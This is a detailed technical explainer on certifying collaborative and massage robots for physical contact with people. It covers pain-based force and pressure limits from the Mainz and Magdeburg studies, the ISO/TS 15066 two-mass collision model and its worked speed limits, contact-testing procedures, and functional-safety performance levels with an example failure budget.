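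The force limits may still be right, because the insurers set them to prevent injury, not pain. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the journal article on the Magdeburg tests, cites early findings that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the load that starts pain. By that rough rule, an impact would begin to injure the breastbone at about 330 newtons, above ISO's limit of 280. But the limits are higher than the estimated injury threshold at the shoulder joint (420 newtons against 330) and the seventh neck vertebra (300 against 240). These two limits most need checking, although the factor of three comes from a handful of studies and may not hold at either point.

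The doctors in Magdeburg banned all tests on the neck muscle because a load there could reach nerves that control vital functions and make a volunteer lose consciousness. Behrens and Pliske therefore estimated its limits from the jaw muscle, at 60 newtons for clamping and 80 for impact. ISO's table permits much more, 150 newtons for clamping and 300 for impact. A certifier would do well to treat the neck like the head and keep the robot away from it.

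One weakness of the impact tests is that the team strapped each body part into a rigid support, but a worker's arm would swing away. The journal article argues that the pendulum's rebound makes the two situations comparable. That is plausible for a light blow, though a free arm might tolerate somewhat more.

### A dispute over the Mainz pressures

The Magdeburg team also repeated part of the Mainz experiment on a control group of 11 people, using the same metal block. The forces at which pain began were fairly similar in the two studies, but the pressures were not. The third-quartile pressure at the fifth lumbar vertebra was 70 N/cm² in the Magdeburg study and 210 N/cm² in the Mainz study. The corresponding figures were 80 and 250 N/cm² at the thigh muscle, and 30 and 110 N/cm² at the jaw muscle. The results were close on the back of the hand and the shin, where little soft tissue covers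 the bone.

Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz values do not represent people's real pain thresholds, and they recommended replacing them. The Magdeburg results come from only eleven people, compared with a hundred at Mainz, but two other findings support the conclusion. A South Korean study of 90 men, which used the same type of block, produced pressures much closer to Magdeburg's. Also, when the Mainz clamping limits are compared with Magdeburg's impact results, people appear to tolerate less than half as much pressure from a bump on the abdomen as from being clamped there, whereas the force measurements show the reverse.

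The two teams' pressures probably differ because of how each team worked out peak pressure, since their forces agreed. The sensing film did not cover the block's rounded edges, where pressure can be highest, so both teams had to estimate the missing values. The Magdeburg team began a computer simulation to check its method but ran out of budget. Neither set of pressures is therefore fully reliable. Until someone resolves the difference, it is safer to use the lower values for soft parts of the body, especially if the tool has a pronounced edge.

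### People outside the studies

The Magdeburg volunteers were all of working age, which in Germany means 16 to 67, and doctors turned away anyone with a condition that might cause complications. Mainz also tested healthy adults, so the table describes a healthy workforce. The Magdeburg team expected industrial workers to have higher thresholds but found no significant difference, so the table did not need to allow for toughness from manual work.

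The limits depend on sex at some points on the body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* proposes limits for a workforce that is 70% male and gives a formula for adjusting them. The owner of a spa whose customers are mostly women would have to recalculate the limits with that formula.

Neither study included children under 16, and the table has no rule for scaling the limits down to a smaller body. The limits protect people only because pain normally begins well before injury. The journal article cites research in which age had little or no effect on pain thresholds, but older people's thin skin may tear, and their brittle bones may crack, at lower forces. This would leave them a smaller safety margin, which the experiments could not detect because they stopped at the first pain.

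An anaesthetised patient gets no warning from pain, and a massage customer whose diabetes has numbed the skin gets less, so neither can be relied on to flinch or call out when the robot presses too hard. In every clamping test, the load also ended the moment the subject felt pain, so the results don't cover the same force held for twenty minutes. Zanella and colleagues observe that existing standards do not address the strain and overuse injuries that prolonged contact can cause.

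The table also has little data for the massage version of the example robot. Its "back and shoulders" region contains only two test points: the fifth lumbar vertebra, which is bone, and the shoulder joint, which the Magdeburg team pressed from the front. Neither study tested the muscles beside the spine or between the shoulder blades, where a massage robot does most of its work. According to the journal article, pain thresholds vary even within small areas, so each limit holds only for its own point. The maker therefore can't apply the 210-newton limit to the whole back.

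### Too strict or too lax

Robot users tend to complain that the limits are too strict, because a lower permitted force means a slower robot, which may not be worth buying. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* predicts that limits based on pain onset will make robots slow, and calls for a debate about whether future standards should allow slightly more severe contact, such as contact at the onset of injury.

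The case for keeping pain as the criterion is partly ethical and partly practical. DGUV holds that nobody can rule out collisions when people and robots share a space, so the strain on the person has to stay low and tolerable. Researchers can also measure pain in volunteers without harming them. By contrast, Zanella and colleagues note that most injury thresholds come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about bruises in living people. Staying below the pain threshold should also keep a healthy person below the injury threshold, even if the exact injury threshold is unknown.

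These reasons are good ones for a factory, where contact is accidental and the worker gains nothing from it, but they are weaker because the table's limits don't match them. On the trunk, the force limits already permit contact that hurts most people, so the choice between basing limits on pain and basing them on injury is less stark than the debate suggests, and relaxing the force limits further would be hard to justify. The limits are too lax to apply to customers and patients without adjustment, because the gap between pain and injury is unknown in the people who are most easily hurt.

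### The next set of limits

ISO noted in the 2016 specification that it expected the force-limiting values to change in future editions. DGUV reports that the standards committees have the Magdeburg results and will consider them in the next revision. Behrens and Pliske finished their report in December 2019, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 still contains the old values.

The replacement for the 2016 specification is a project called ISO 15066-1. According to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, it covers biomechanical thresholds and data for physical contact with "robots or moving machine parts", a wider scope than the 2016 specification had. Work began on 23 June 2025. DIN lists the project as an approved work item, which means ISO has agreed to the work but has not yet circulated a committee draft.

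A parallel effort to set limits for machinery in general has stalled. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), draft technical report 21260, proposes limits on force, pressure and energy for contact with any moving machine part, for the body up to and including the shoulders. The draft went back to its committee in February 2026, according to ISO's catalogue. For now, Annex M is the recognised reference for certifiers, but the Magdeburg measurements are better evidence for blunt contact. The standard does not prevent an integrator from applying whichever value is lower.

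## Calculating the permitted speed and checking it by measurement

Annex M sets limits on force and pressure, but how hard a robot hits someone depends largely on its speed at contact. Integrators therefore use a simple collision model to convert each force limit into a speed limit before they run the robot near people. They then drive the robot into an instrument that imitates the body part and measure the impact. ISO 10218-2:2025 requires this measurement, so the calculated speed is only a first estimate.

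### Two masses and a spring

The model in ISO/TS 15066 reduces a collision to two blocks on a straight track with a spring between them. One block stands for the robot, the other for the body part, and the spring for the flesh that gives way. The quantities are:

- v, the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, in metres per second
- F, the permitted force, in newtons
- k, the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre of compression
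- m_robot, the robot's effective mass, meaning the share of its mass that takes part in the collision
- m_body, the effective mass of the body part

Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation in full, starting with the body part at rest:

1. Before contact, all the momentum belongs to the robot and equals m_robot × v.
2. On contact, the spring compresses. The robot slows and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force at its highest. Momentum is conserved, so the shared speed is v × m_robot / (m_robot + m_body).
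3. The two blocks now carry less energy of motion than the robot did before. The difference is ½ × m × v², where 1/m = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body. Engineers call m the reduced mass.
4. The spring holds the missing energy. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F² / 2k.
5. Setting the two amounts equal gives the speed at which the force just reaches its limit:

v = F / √(k × m)

The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A light body part permits a higher speed because it moves away before the spring compresses very far.

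The paper by Zanella and colleagues contains two slips, neither of which affects the main formula. First, the paper also expresses the speed through U, the energy the tissue can store at the permitted force, and the last form of that equation appears to be misprinted. It multiplies √(1/m) by U, which doesn't give units of speed. Since U = F² / 2k, the term F / √k equals √(2U), and the correct form is v = √(2U / m). Second, the paper gives F / √(k × the lighter mass) as an upper bound on the permitted speed, but it is a lower bound because m is smaller than the lighter mass.

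The speed v is the robot's speed relative to the worker. If the limit is 1 metre per second and the worker reaches towards the tool at 0.4, the robot may move towards the worker at no more than 0.6.

### The speeds for the example robot

The standard estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload, including the tool. The halving roughly accounts for the links near the base, which move much less than the wrist. For the example robot, the estimate is 20/2 + 2 = 12 kg.

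The values for the body come from the standard's body model, which *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces. In this model, a hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and a chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. For both, the force limit is 140 newtons for clamping and 280 newtons for an impact.

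These masses differ from what the body parts actually weigh. Zanella and colleagues note that an average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the standard uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but the standard uses 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull the leg away.

For a hand in open air, 1/m = 1/12 + 1/0.6, so m is about 0.57 kg. With k at 75,000 newtons per metre, √(k × m) is about 207, and 280 / 207 gives 1.35 metres per second. The other two cases follow in the same way:

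| Contact | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Body mass (kg) | Reduced mass (kg) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 1.35 |
| Chest, free to move | 280 | 25 | 40 | 9.2 | 0.58 |
| Hand, clamped | 140 | 75 | infinite | 12 | 0.15 |

The chest is three times softer than the hand, which on its own would permit a speed 1.7 times higher. But the chest is so heavy that it barely moves away when hit, and the reduced mass is sixteen times greater. The speed limit for the chest is therefore less than half the limit for the hand.

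A hand trapped against the bench top can't move away, so it behaves as if it were infinitely heavy. The term 1/m_body becomes zero and the reduced mass rises to the robot's full 12 kg. This cuts the permitted speed to less than a quarter of its value for the same hand in open air. The lower force limit for clamping halves it again, to one ninth of the open-air value.

At 1.35 metres per second, 12 kg of robot has about 11 joules of kinetic energy. If the hand is free to move, only about half a joule goes into compressing it. If the hand is against the bench, all 11 joules go into compressing it, and the model predicts a peak force of nearly 1,300 newtons, nine times the clamping limit. The integrator therefore needs at least two speeds for the bench, a faster one for moving sideways well above the surface and a slow one for the final descent.

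A massage on a table is closer to the clamped case, because the table keeps the customer's back from recoiling. The clamped formula, with the standard's values for the back, gives an approach speed of about 0.32 metres per second. The formula covers only the tool's initial contact, not the pressing that follows.

The integrator also has to repeat the calculation for pressure. If the tool hits the back of the hand with a narrow edge of 0.4 cm², the impact limit of 380 N/cm² allows only 152 newtons, and the permitted speed falls from 1.35 to 0.73 metres per second. If the edge clamps the hand, the permitted speed is 0.08 metres per second. These speeds are optimistic because they are based on uniform pressure across the edge.

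Padding, by contrast, raises the permitted speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) extends the formula to include the energy that a soft cover absorbs. In its example, a pad that compresses by 16 millimetres and has a stiffness of 3 newtons per millimetre absorbs about 0.38 joules, almost three times the energy permitted for a clamped hand. On the example robot, such a pad would raise the speed limit for clamping from 0.15 to about 0.29 metres per second, provided that it compresses fully. Nearly doubling the speed makes the padding worthwhile, although it must not get in the way of the work or the cameras.

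### Clamping, mass and bounce

Zanella and colleagues object that the standard has no separate model for clamping. In their reading, the standard lowers the force limit for clamping but keeps the same body mass, as if a trapped hand could still recoil. For the example robot, this approach would permit a speed of 0.68 metres per second instead of 0.15. At 0.68 metres per second, the model with an immovable hand predicts a peak force of about 640 newtons, more than four times the limit.

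This error is a factor of √(1 + m_robot / m_body), so it grows as the body part gets lighter relative to the robot. The factor is 4.6 for the hand but only 1.14 for the chest. The model is therefore least reliable for hands, which are the body part most likely to get trapped at a bench.

In their 2022 paper *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues interpret the specification as offering the formula only for impacts and leaving clamped contact to experiment. If so, the standard is incomplete rather than wrong. Either way, an integrator who wants to plan for clamping should treat the body part as infinitely heavy, as Kirschner and colleagues and Svarny and colleagues each tried in 2022.

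The second objection concerns the robot's mass. The standard gives the example robot 12 kg in every posture, but effective mass depends on the posture and on the direction of the blow. An arm with a bent elbow gives way easily in some directions. An almost straight arm, pushed along its length, hardly gives way at all and feels far heavier. The exact expression is

m_robot = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

where u is the direction of the impact, M describes how the robot's mass resists movement of each joint, and J relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the contact point. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the constant estimate can err either way. Where it is too high, the robot runs slower than necessary. Where it is too low, the permitted speed is unsafe.

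They tested this on a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, by computing its exact mass at points 5 centimetres apart throughout its reach, in twenty directions at each point. The standard's method gives a constant estimate of 5.5 kg. Using that estimate instead of the exact mass lowered the average speed limit to 57% of its exact-mass value for the chest and 90% for the hand, so the estimate is usually cautious, at least for this arm.

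Zanella and colleagues expect the exact mass to improve both safety and productivity, but it made the force predictions less accurate when Kirschner and colleagues tested clamped contact. They drove a Franka arm into an artificial hand on a fixed mount, at speeds for which the formula predicted a peak of 280 newtons. With the standard's mass estimate, the speed was 0.40 metres per second, and the measured peaks at two positions were 228 and 289 newtons. With the exact mass, which was only 2.9 kg, the speed was 0.55 metres per second, and the peaks were 347 and 413 newtons.

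A likely reason is that the formula treats the robot as a coasting mass, whereas a robot's motors keep pushing until the controller detects the contact. Svarny and colleagues worked out what mass would explain their measurements. For one arm in slow, clamped contact, they got about 60 kg instead of the calculated 12.5 kg. The exact mass may still be the better choice for impacts in open air, which end before the motors contribute much.

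Even the simple estimate depends on data that manufacturers often don't publish. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable manufacturer data on joint masses for only one of their four robots, the UR10e. They estimated its effective mass at 10.9 kg, while Svarny and colleagues used 15 kg for the same model. This difference alone changes the permitted clamping speed by about 17%.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Real bodies do bounce a little, so critics have asked whether this assumption makes the limits too cautious or not cautious enough. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks when the tissue, modelled as a spring, is most compressed, before any bounce. Their derivation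 still assumes that the tissue loses no energy as it compresses. Real tissue does lose some, but this assumption is weaker than the original one and leads to the same formula.

The paper also estimates how much speed a robot loses when it can't identify what it might hit. If the Franka arm can't detect which body part is in its way, its speed limit must be set for the face. That limit is about 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if clamping is possible. A robot that could reliably recognise a torso or a human arm with nothing behind it could move more than ten times faster. This gives makers a strong commercial reason to use a perception model to set the speed.

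### Preparing a contact test

ISO 10218-2:2025 explicitly prohibits replacing physical tests with simulations or mathematical estimates, according to *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). Integrators may use simulation only to find likely contact points.

The detailed test method is in ISO/PAS 5672, a provisional document that ISO (2023) published to support the robot standards. It covers industrial and service robots in professional use, so it applies to the example robot in both a factory and a spa. It excludes consumer and medical robots, though testers may use its methods for those robots. It also excludes friction and shearing, a significant gap for a massage head that drags across skin.

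The integrator begins with a list of contacts, which has to come from the risk assessment because ISO/PAS 5672 does not explain how to identify them. At the bench, the list would include a hand under the descending tool, a hand struck in open air, a forearm caught between the robot arm and a fixture, and a blow to the chest as the worker leans in. For each contact, the integrator looks for the worst realistic combination of speed, posture, payload and edge. The dangerous edge may be on the robot or on a fixture that the robot pushes the person against, and ISO/PAS 5672 has separate instructions for preparing each case.

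The robot's posture makes a large difference to the measured peaks. Kirschner and colleagues tested each of their four robots at two positions, one 10 to 20 centimetres closer to the robot's base than the other. At the same speed, the closer position gave peaks 19 to 46% higher against the artificial hand. An integrator who tests only the farther position could miss these higher peaks.

The instrument is a plate on a spring, with a force sensor to measure the total load. A rubber pad on top imitates skin and muscle. A pressure sensor, either a film that changes colour or an electronic grid, shows how the load is distributed. The tester changes the spring and pad to suit the body part. To imitate the back of a hand, Svarny and colleagues used a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre and a fairly hard pad. Their instrument measured forces from 20 to 500 newtons, a thousand times a second, with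 a certified error of up to 3 newtons.

For pinching and crushing, the tester fixes the instrument to something rigid, since a trapped hand can't move. For impacts in open air, ISO describes two methods. In one, the measuring unit can move away when the robot hits it. In the other, the instrument stays fixed and the tester converts the result afterwards. The model in this section gives the conversion factor as

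√(m_body / (m_body + m_robot))

For the example robot and a hand, the factor is about 0.22, so the tester would count a reading of 400 newtons as about 87 newtons.

Neither a fixed nor a moving instrument works well for measuring a fast blow to a light hand. At 1.35 metres per second, a fixed instrument would have to withstand nearly 1,300 newtons, far above the 500-newton range of the instruments that Kirschner and Svarny used. It is hard to make a moving instrument light enough. The moving part of Svarny and colleagues' rig weighed 5.3 kg, almost nine times the hand mass given in the standard. The example robot would hit that rig with about 710 newtons, compared with 280 for a real hand, according to the model. The highest of the three calculated speeds is therefore the hardest to verify, and an integrator may have to accept a lower speed that the equipment can confirm.

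### Running the test and reading the result

The tester runs the robot with the program, payload and safety settings it will have in use. The settings matter as much as the speed. Svarny and colleagues recorded 2,250 collisions with three robots, with and without a soft, pressure-sensitive cover. In open-air impacts, the cover's padding cut the peak force by about 40%, whether or not its sensors were switched on. In clamped contact, the robot's reaction mattered more. When the cover triggered the UR10e's emergency stop, peak forces were on average 56% lower than with no cover. When it triggered a milder protective stop under the same robot settings, they were only 10% lower. In a few cases, the robot stayed within the impact limit at up to four times the speed the formula allowed.

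One run isn't enough, because robots and instruments both vary. Kirschner and Svarny each repeated most measurements three times. If the three peaks differ, the cautious choice is to compare the highest with the limit.

The result is a curve of force against time. It usually starts with a sharp peak when the robot makes contact. The force then drops to zero if the body part is free to move away, or settles at a lower level for as long as the robot keeps pressing if the body part is clamped. The tester compares the peak with the impact limit, and any force remaining after half a second with the clamping limit. The tester makes the same two comparisons for pressure.

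ISO/TS 15066 is ambiguous about which force limit applies to a brief pinch. Kirschner and colleagues point out that it defines the two kinds of contact partly by whether the body part can move away and partly by how long the force lasts. Suppose the tool traps a hand against the bench, peaks at 200 newtons, and backs off after 0.3 seconds. The robot fails if the 140-newton limit applies because the hand was trapped, but passes if the 280-newton impact limit applies because the contact was short. A white paper from the certification group TÜV Austria supports using the impact limit. The instruments' software also does this, comparing the early part of the force curve with the impact limit whether or not the hand was trapped.

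For the example robot, the permitted speed where clamping is possible is 0.15 metres per second under the 140-newton limit and 0.30 under the 280-newton limit. The Magdeburg pendulum tests are the closest match to this situation because the volunteers' body parts could not swing away. In those tests, pain began at 250 newtons on the back of the weaker hand. This suggests that 280 newtons is slightly too high for a brief pinch and that 140 is stricter than pain alone would require. An integrator who uses the higher limit should at least say so in the test report and show that the robot always backs off in time.

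Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes of testing to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part. With three contact points and two body parts, that comes to about 5.2 hours, not counting pressure measurements or changes to the robot's path. They argue that such long tests make flexible workplaces uneconomical, because the integrator has to repeat them after every change to the installation. They propose maps of measured collision forces for each robot model, so that testers can start near the right speed.

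### Mistakes that show up in the record

Some mistakes leave a recognisable trace in the test record:

| Sign in the record | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The peak has a flat top | The force exceeded the range of the sensor or its electronics | Discard the run and start again at a lower speed |
| The force ripples after the first peak | The stand is loose, the instrument is vibrating, or the robot itself is shaking | Stiffen the mount and repeat; if the ripple remains, treat it as real |
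| The force dips below zero after the impact | A piezoelectric sensor, which responds to changes in force and not to steady force | Use another type of sensor for the sustained phase |
| The pressure image shows a hot spot where the tool did not press | The film bulged around a curved or sharp tool | Repeat with a sensor that follows the tool's shape |
| The peaks are far below the calculation | The tester may have fitted the wrong spring or pad | Check the parts against the body region and repeat |

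Using the wrong spring is easy to overlook because the curve looks normal. Force in the model rises with the square root of stiffness, so a hand test done with a chest spring would show about 160 newtons when the true force is 280. The test report should name the spring and pad for every run and give the robot's measured speed, posture and software settings. The 2025 standard also requires the integrator to list the effective masses and contact areas in the instruction handbook, as Hartmann and colleagues note in their comparison of the two editions. A later owner can then see which conditions the test covered.

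Errors in the instrument itself are harder to spot. The 2026 review of measuring devices cites experiments in which moving parts inside the instrument made the reading 10 to 25% higher than the true force. Standard instruments can also read too low when an impact lasts less than about 10 milliseconds, because they respond too slowly. According to the model, the example robot's impact with a free hand lasts about 9 milliseconds, so the instrument might understate the force.

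It is unclear how much readings differ between instruments in practice. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) tested three devices with a linear motor and a pendulum and found that peak forces differed by 5% on average. The 2026 review describes the differences between certified devices as extreme, especially in fast, open-air impacts by a real robot. The 2022 figure may be smaller because the impacts were controlled in a laboratory. Even with a 5% difference, a reading of 138 newtons doesn't convincingly show that a robot meets a limit of 140.

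### When a learned planner chooses the motion

These tests suit a robot that repeats a fixed program. The example robot's planner can choose a new path with every camera image, and nobody can spend five hours testing each path.

A new path can make contact worse even if the hardware and top speed stay the same. The planner might bring the tool closer to the base, where peaks were higher in the Kirschner tests, or rotate it so that an edge leads instead of a flat face. It might also replace a sideways approach with a downward one, so that the tool traps a hand it would otherwise have knocked aside. In the worked figures, that last change alone lowers the permitted speed from 1.35 to 0.15 metres per second.

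Recalculating the limit for each path is possible in principle, but it needs information that the robot may not have. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a method that uses the robot's exact effective mass. It assumes that the person stands still and that their pose and the critical contact point are known. At a busy bench, the robot depends on its perception model for this information, and the worker's hands are rarely still.

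The integrator can instead set a maximum speed, a permitted region and a range of tool angles for the planner, then measure the worst contacts possible within those boundaries. Simulation can search thousands of possible motions for the few that need a physical test. The results hold only if something other than the planner enforces the boundaries. The robot may also have to move slowly, because if the planner could trap a hand anywhere in the region, the clamped limit applies throughout it.

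A maker might prefer to test a random sample of the planner's motions. If 300 motions produce no excessive force, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of motions drawn in the same way would exceed the limit. A robot that makes 2,000 motions in a shift could still make up to about 20 that injure a hand in the wrong place. The result also applies only to the tasks, people and surroundings in the sample, and the maker would need to test a new sample after retraining the planner.

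## Showing that protective functions are reliable enough

A speed limit of 0.15 metres per second protects a trapped hand only if the robot's controls enforce it. If the speed sensor sticks at a low reading, the arm may come down far too fast, even though the calculation and the contact test were correct. The certifier therefore has to show that the parts enforcing the limit rarely fail.

Engineers call this functional safety. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* defines it as dealing with the hazards that arise when a control system fails. Engineers analyze it one safety function at a time, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides each function into detection, evaluation and reaction. For the example robot's force limit, joint sensors measure the load and a safety controller compares it with the limit. If the load is too high,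 heavy-duty switches called contactors cut the motor power, and brakes hold the arm. If any one stage fails, the worker loses the protection.

Before choosing parts, the designer writes down what triggers a protective function, how the robot must respond, how quickly, and what happens in a power cut. ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry association, calls this specification the most important document, because any error in it carries through to everything built on it. Robot makers now have more of these specifications to write, because the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

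### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, and IEC 62061 grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 3. Both scales are based on the average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone. This rate excludes faults that only stop the robot unnecessarily.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL by failure rate | Average time between failures at the worst permitted rate |
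|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 years |

The times assume a robot that runs day and night. They look very long for a single machine but less so for a fleet. A thousand robots that each run 2,000 hours a year together run two million hours a year. At the highest failure rate PL d permits, the fleet would have two dangerous failures a year, and at the highest rate PL b permits, it would have 20. Most of these failures would injure nobody, because an injury also requires the arm to exceed its limit while a person is within reach.

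IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1 grade the reliability of protective functions differently. DGUV explains that IEC 62061 starts from the probability of failure, while ISO 13849-1 also prescribes particular circuit structures and covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical parts as well as electrical ones. The 2021 edition of IEC 62061 is no longer restricted to electrical systems, so the choice between the standards matters less than it used to. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025) updates DGUV's guidance for the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1.

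ISO 13849-1 uses a decision tree to find the level a function needs. Its three questions are whether the injury could be irreversible, whether a person is exposed often or for long, and whether the person can avoid the harm. ZVEI's draft scoring scheme for the last question treats a machine part moving faster than 1 metre per second as impossible to escape. The example robot is permitted to move at 1.35 metres per second in open air. At that speed it could crush a hand that is often within reach and has no time to withdraw. These answers lead to PL e.

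ISO 10218-2 sets default levels, so the integrator can skip most of this exercise. IBF Solutions lists PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop, the reduced-speed limit and the enabling function, which stops the robot unless an operator holds a switch in the right position. The emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1, probably because it depends on somebody pressing a button and designers therefore treat it as a supplement to the main protection.

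ISO 10218 excludes the massage version, so the maker has to go back to the decision tree. A customer lying face down can't avoid the tool at any speed, so the tree leads to PL e if the arm is strong enough to cause lasting injury. If the arm is too weak to do more than bruise, the tree leads to PL c, which requires less elaborate electronics.

### Random faults and design faults

Random hardware faults happen when parts wear out or break. Nobody can predict when a particular sensor will fail, but manufacturers can estimate failure rates from tests and field data, and the designer can add them up.

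Systematic faults come from mistakes in the specification, design, software or settings. If an engineer enters a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second instead of 0.15, a PL e circuit will reliably enforce the wrong limit. ZVEI classes all software failures as systematic because software doesn't wear out. Every copy of a program contains the same bugs, which appear whenever the conditions that trigger them recur.

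A failure rate can't describe these faults, so the standards try to prevent them by setting rules for how software is developed. Developers write requirements, build the software in stages and test each stage against the matching requirement. For many applications, they use restricted programming languages that leave less room for error. Under IEC 62061, an independent person has to validate the finished software, so a small company may need to hire an outside firm.

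Older British evidence suggests that systematic faults cause most control-system incidents. *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analyses such incidents. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of 34 incidents, design and implementation in 15%, and changes after commissioning in 20%. The sample is small and dates from 1995, although HSE maintained in 2003 that the findings still applied. If the proportions are roughly right for robots, the failure rate on a certificate leaves out the more common causes of failure.

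### Redundancy, self-tests and shared causes

Designers protect against random faults mainly by doubling parts and testing them. ISO 13849-1 sorts the structures into five categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so one fault can disable the protective function. Category 2 adds periodic tests to a single channel. In categories 3 and 4, no single fault disables the function, usually because there are two channels. Category 4 must also withstand a build-up of undetected faults.

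Suppose a speed sensor fails dangerously once in a million hours on average. The designer adds a second, identical sensor, and the controller tests both once a day and stops the arm if either has failed. The worker then loses protection only if both sensors fail on the same day. If the failures are independent, that happens about 2.4 times in 100 billion hours.

The two sensors are seldom fully independent. A voltage surge, a leaking coolant pipe or a bad production batch can disable both together. Ding and colleagues use a common-cause factor of 10%, meaning that one failure in ten disables both sensors, and describe this figure as conservative. The pair then fails once in ten million hours, about 4,000 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Adding a third identical sensor or an hourly test would barely reduce that rate. The designer gains more by routing the cables separately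 or using two kinds of sensor. ISO 13849-1 has a checklist of such measures, and a redundant design must score at least 65 points on it.

Tests help only with the faults they can detect, and the share of dangerous failures a test detects is its diagnostic coverage. A contactor has no diagnostic coverage by itself, as ZVEI points out, because the controller cannot distinguish welded contacts from working ones. Coverage can reach 99% if the controller reads a second set of contacts mechanically linked to the first and the robot stops when they reveal a fault.

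### A failure budget for the force limit

The designer estimates a whole safety function's rate of dangerous failures by adding up the rates of its stages. Ding and colleagues reproduce a Siemens example for an emergency stop, in which the button, the safety controller and two contactors together have 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, well below the limit of 100 for PL e.

The example robot's force limit has many more parts. Suppose the arm has six joints, each with two load sensors and a brake. The budget below uses the Siemens figures for the controller and contactors, and invented but plausible figures for the sensors and brakes.

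| Stage | Parts | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Six pairs of load sensors, 30 per pair | 180 |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with its inputs and outputs | 5 |
| Reaction | Two monitored contactors that cut motor power | 1.5 |
| Reaction | Six brakes, 20 each | 120 |
| Total | | about 306 |

The total meets PL d, which permits up to 1,000. The sensors and brakes account for 98% of it, so a more expensive controller would barely reduce it. If the maker saved money by fitting one sensor per joint, each with a rate of 1,000, the total would rise to about 6,100 and the function would drop to PL b, even with the same controller and brakes.

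The budget should include the brakes because an arm without power can sink under its own weight onto a hand beneath it. Makers sometimes quote a failure rate for the electronics alone, and an integrator who relies on that figure would miss 120 of the 306 failures in this example. Besides achieving a low enough total, the designer must meet the requirements for structure, diagnostic coverage, common-cause failures and software.

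Simple addition also assumes that the designer knows the rate for each stage. For unusual combinations of channels and tests, ISO published a technical report in 2026 on Markov models, which calculate how often a system passes from working, through partly failed, to dangerous. Some stages have no known rate. In the humanoid that Ding and colleagues studied, a balancing program replaces the contactors, because cutting the power would make the robot fall. Nobody has established how often that program fails dangerously, so the designer cannot calculate a total for the budget.

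### Two classes of robot

Until 2025, ISO 10218-1 required PL d or SIL 2 of every industrial robot. The new edition sets separate levels for its two robot classes:

- Class I robots have at most 10 kg of moving mass, can exert at most 50 newtons and can move at most 250 millimetres per second. Their safety functions need PL b or SIL 1.
- Class II covers all other industrial robots. Their safety functions need PL d or SIL 2.

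A Class I robot must meet all three limits without help from its safety functions, so a software cap of 50 newtons doesn't count. The example robot's 20 kg of moving mass puts it in Class II.

The reasoning follows the usual order of remedies. If the motors are too weak to hurt anyone, a failed speed limit does little harm, and the maker can use cheaper circuits. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), which is based on the final drafts, traces the 50-newton figure to the Mainz pain study. That force is below every force limit in ISO's table. Spread over the minimum test area of 0.5 cm², it gives 100 N/cm², just below the lowest pressure limit, 110 N/cm² for the face.

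That margin disappears under the lower Magdeburg thresholds, such as 50 newtons at the lowest neck vertebra and 30 N/cm² at the jaw muscle. If those thresholds are right, a Class I robot might cause pain, though at these forces it is unlikely to injure a healthy adult. Ferraro and colleagues found that the drafts specify a contact area of 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another. For the same force, the smaller area doubles the pressure.

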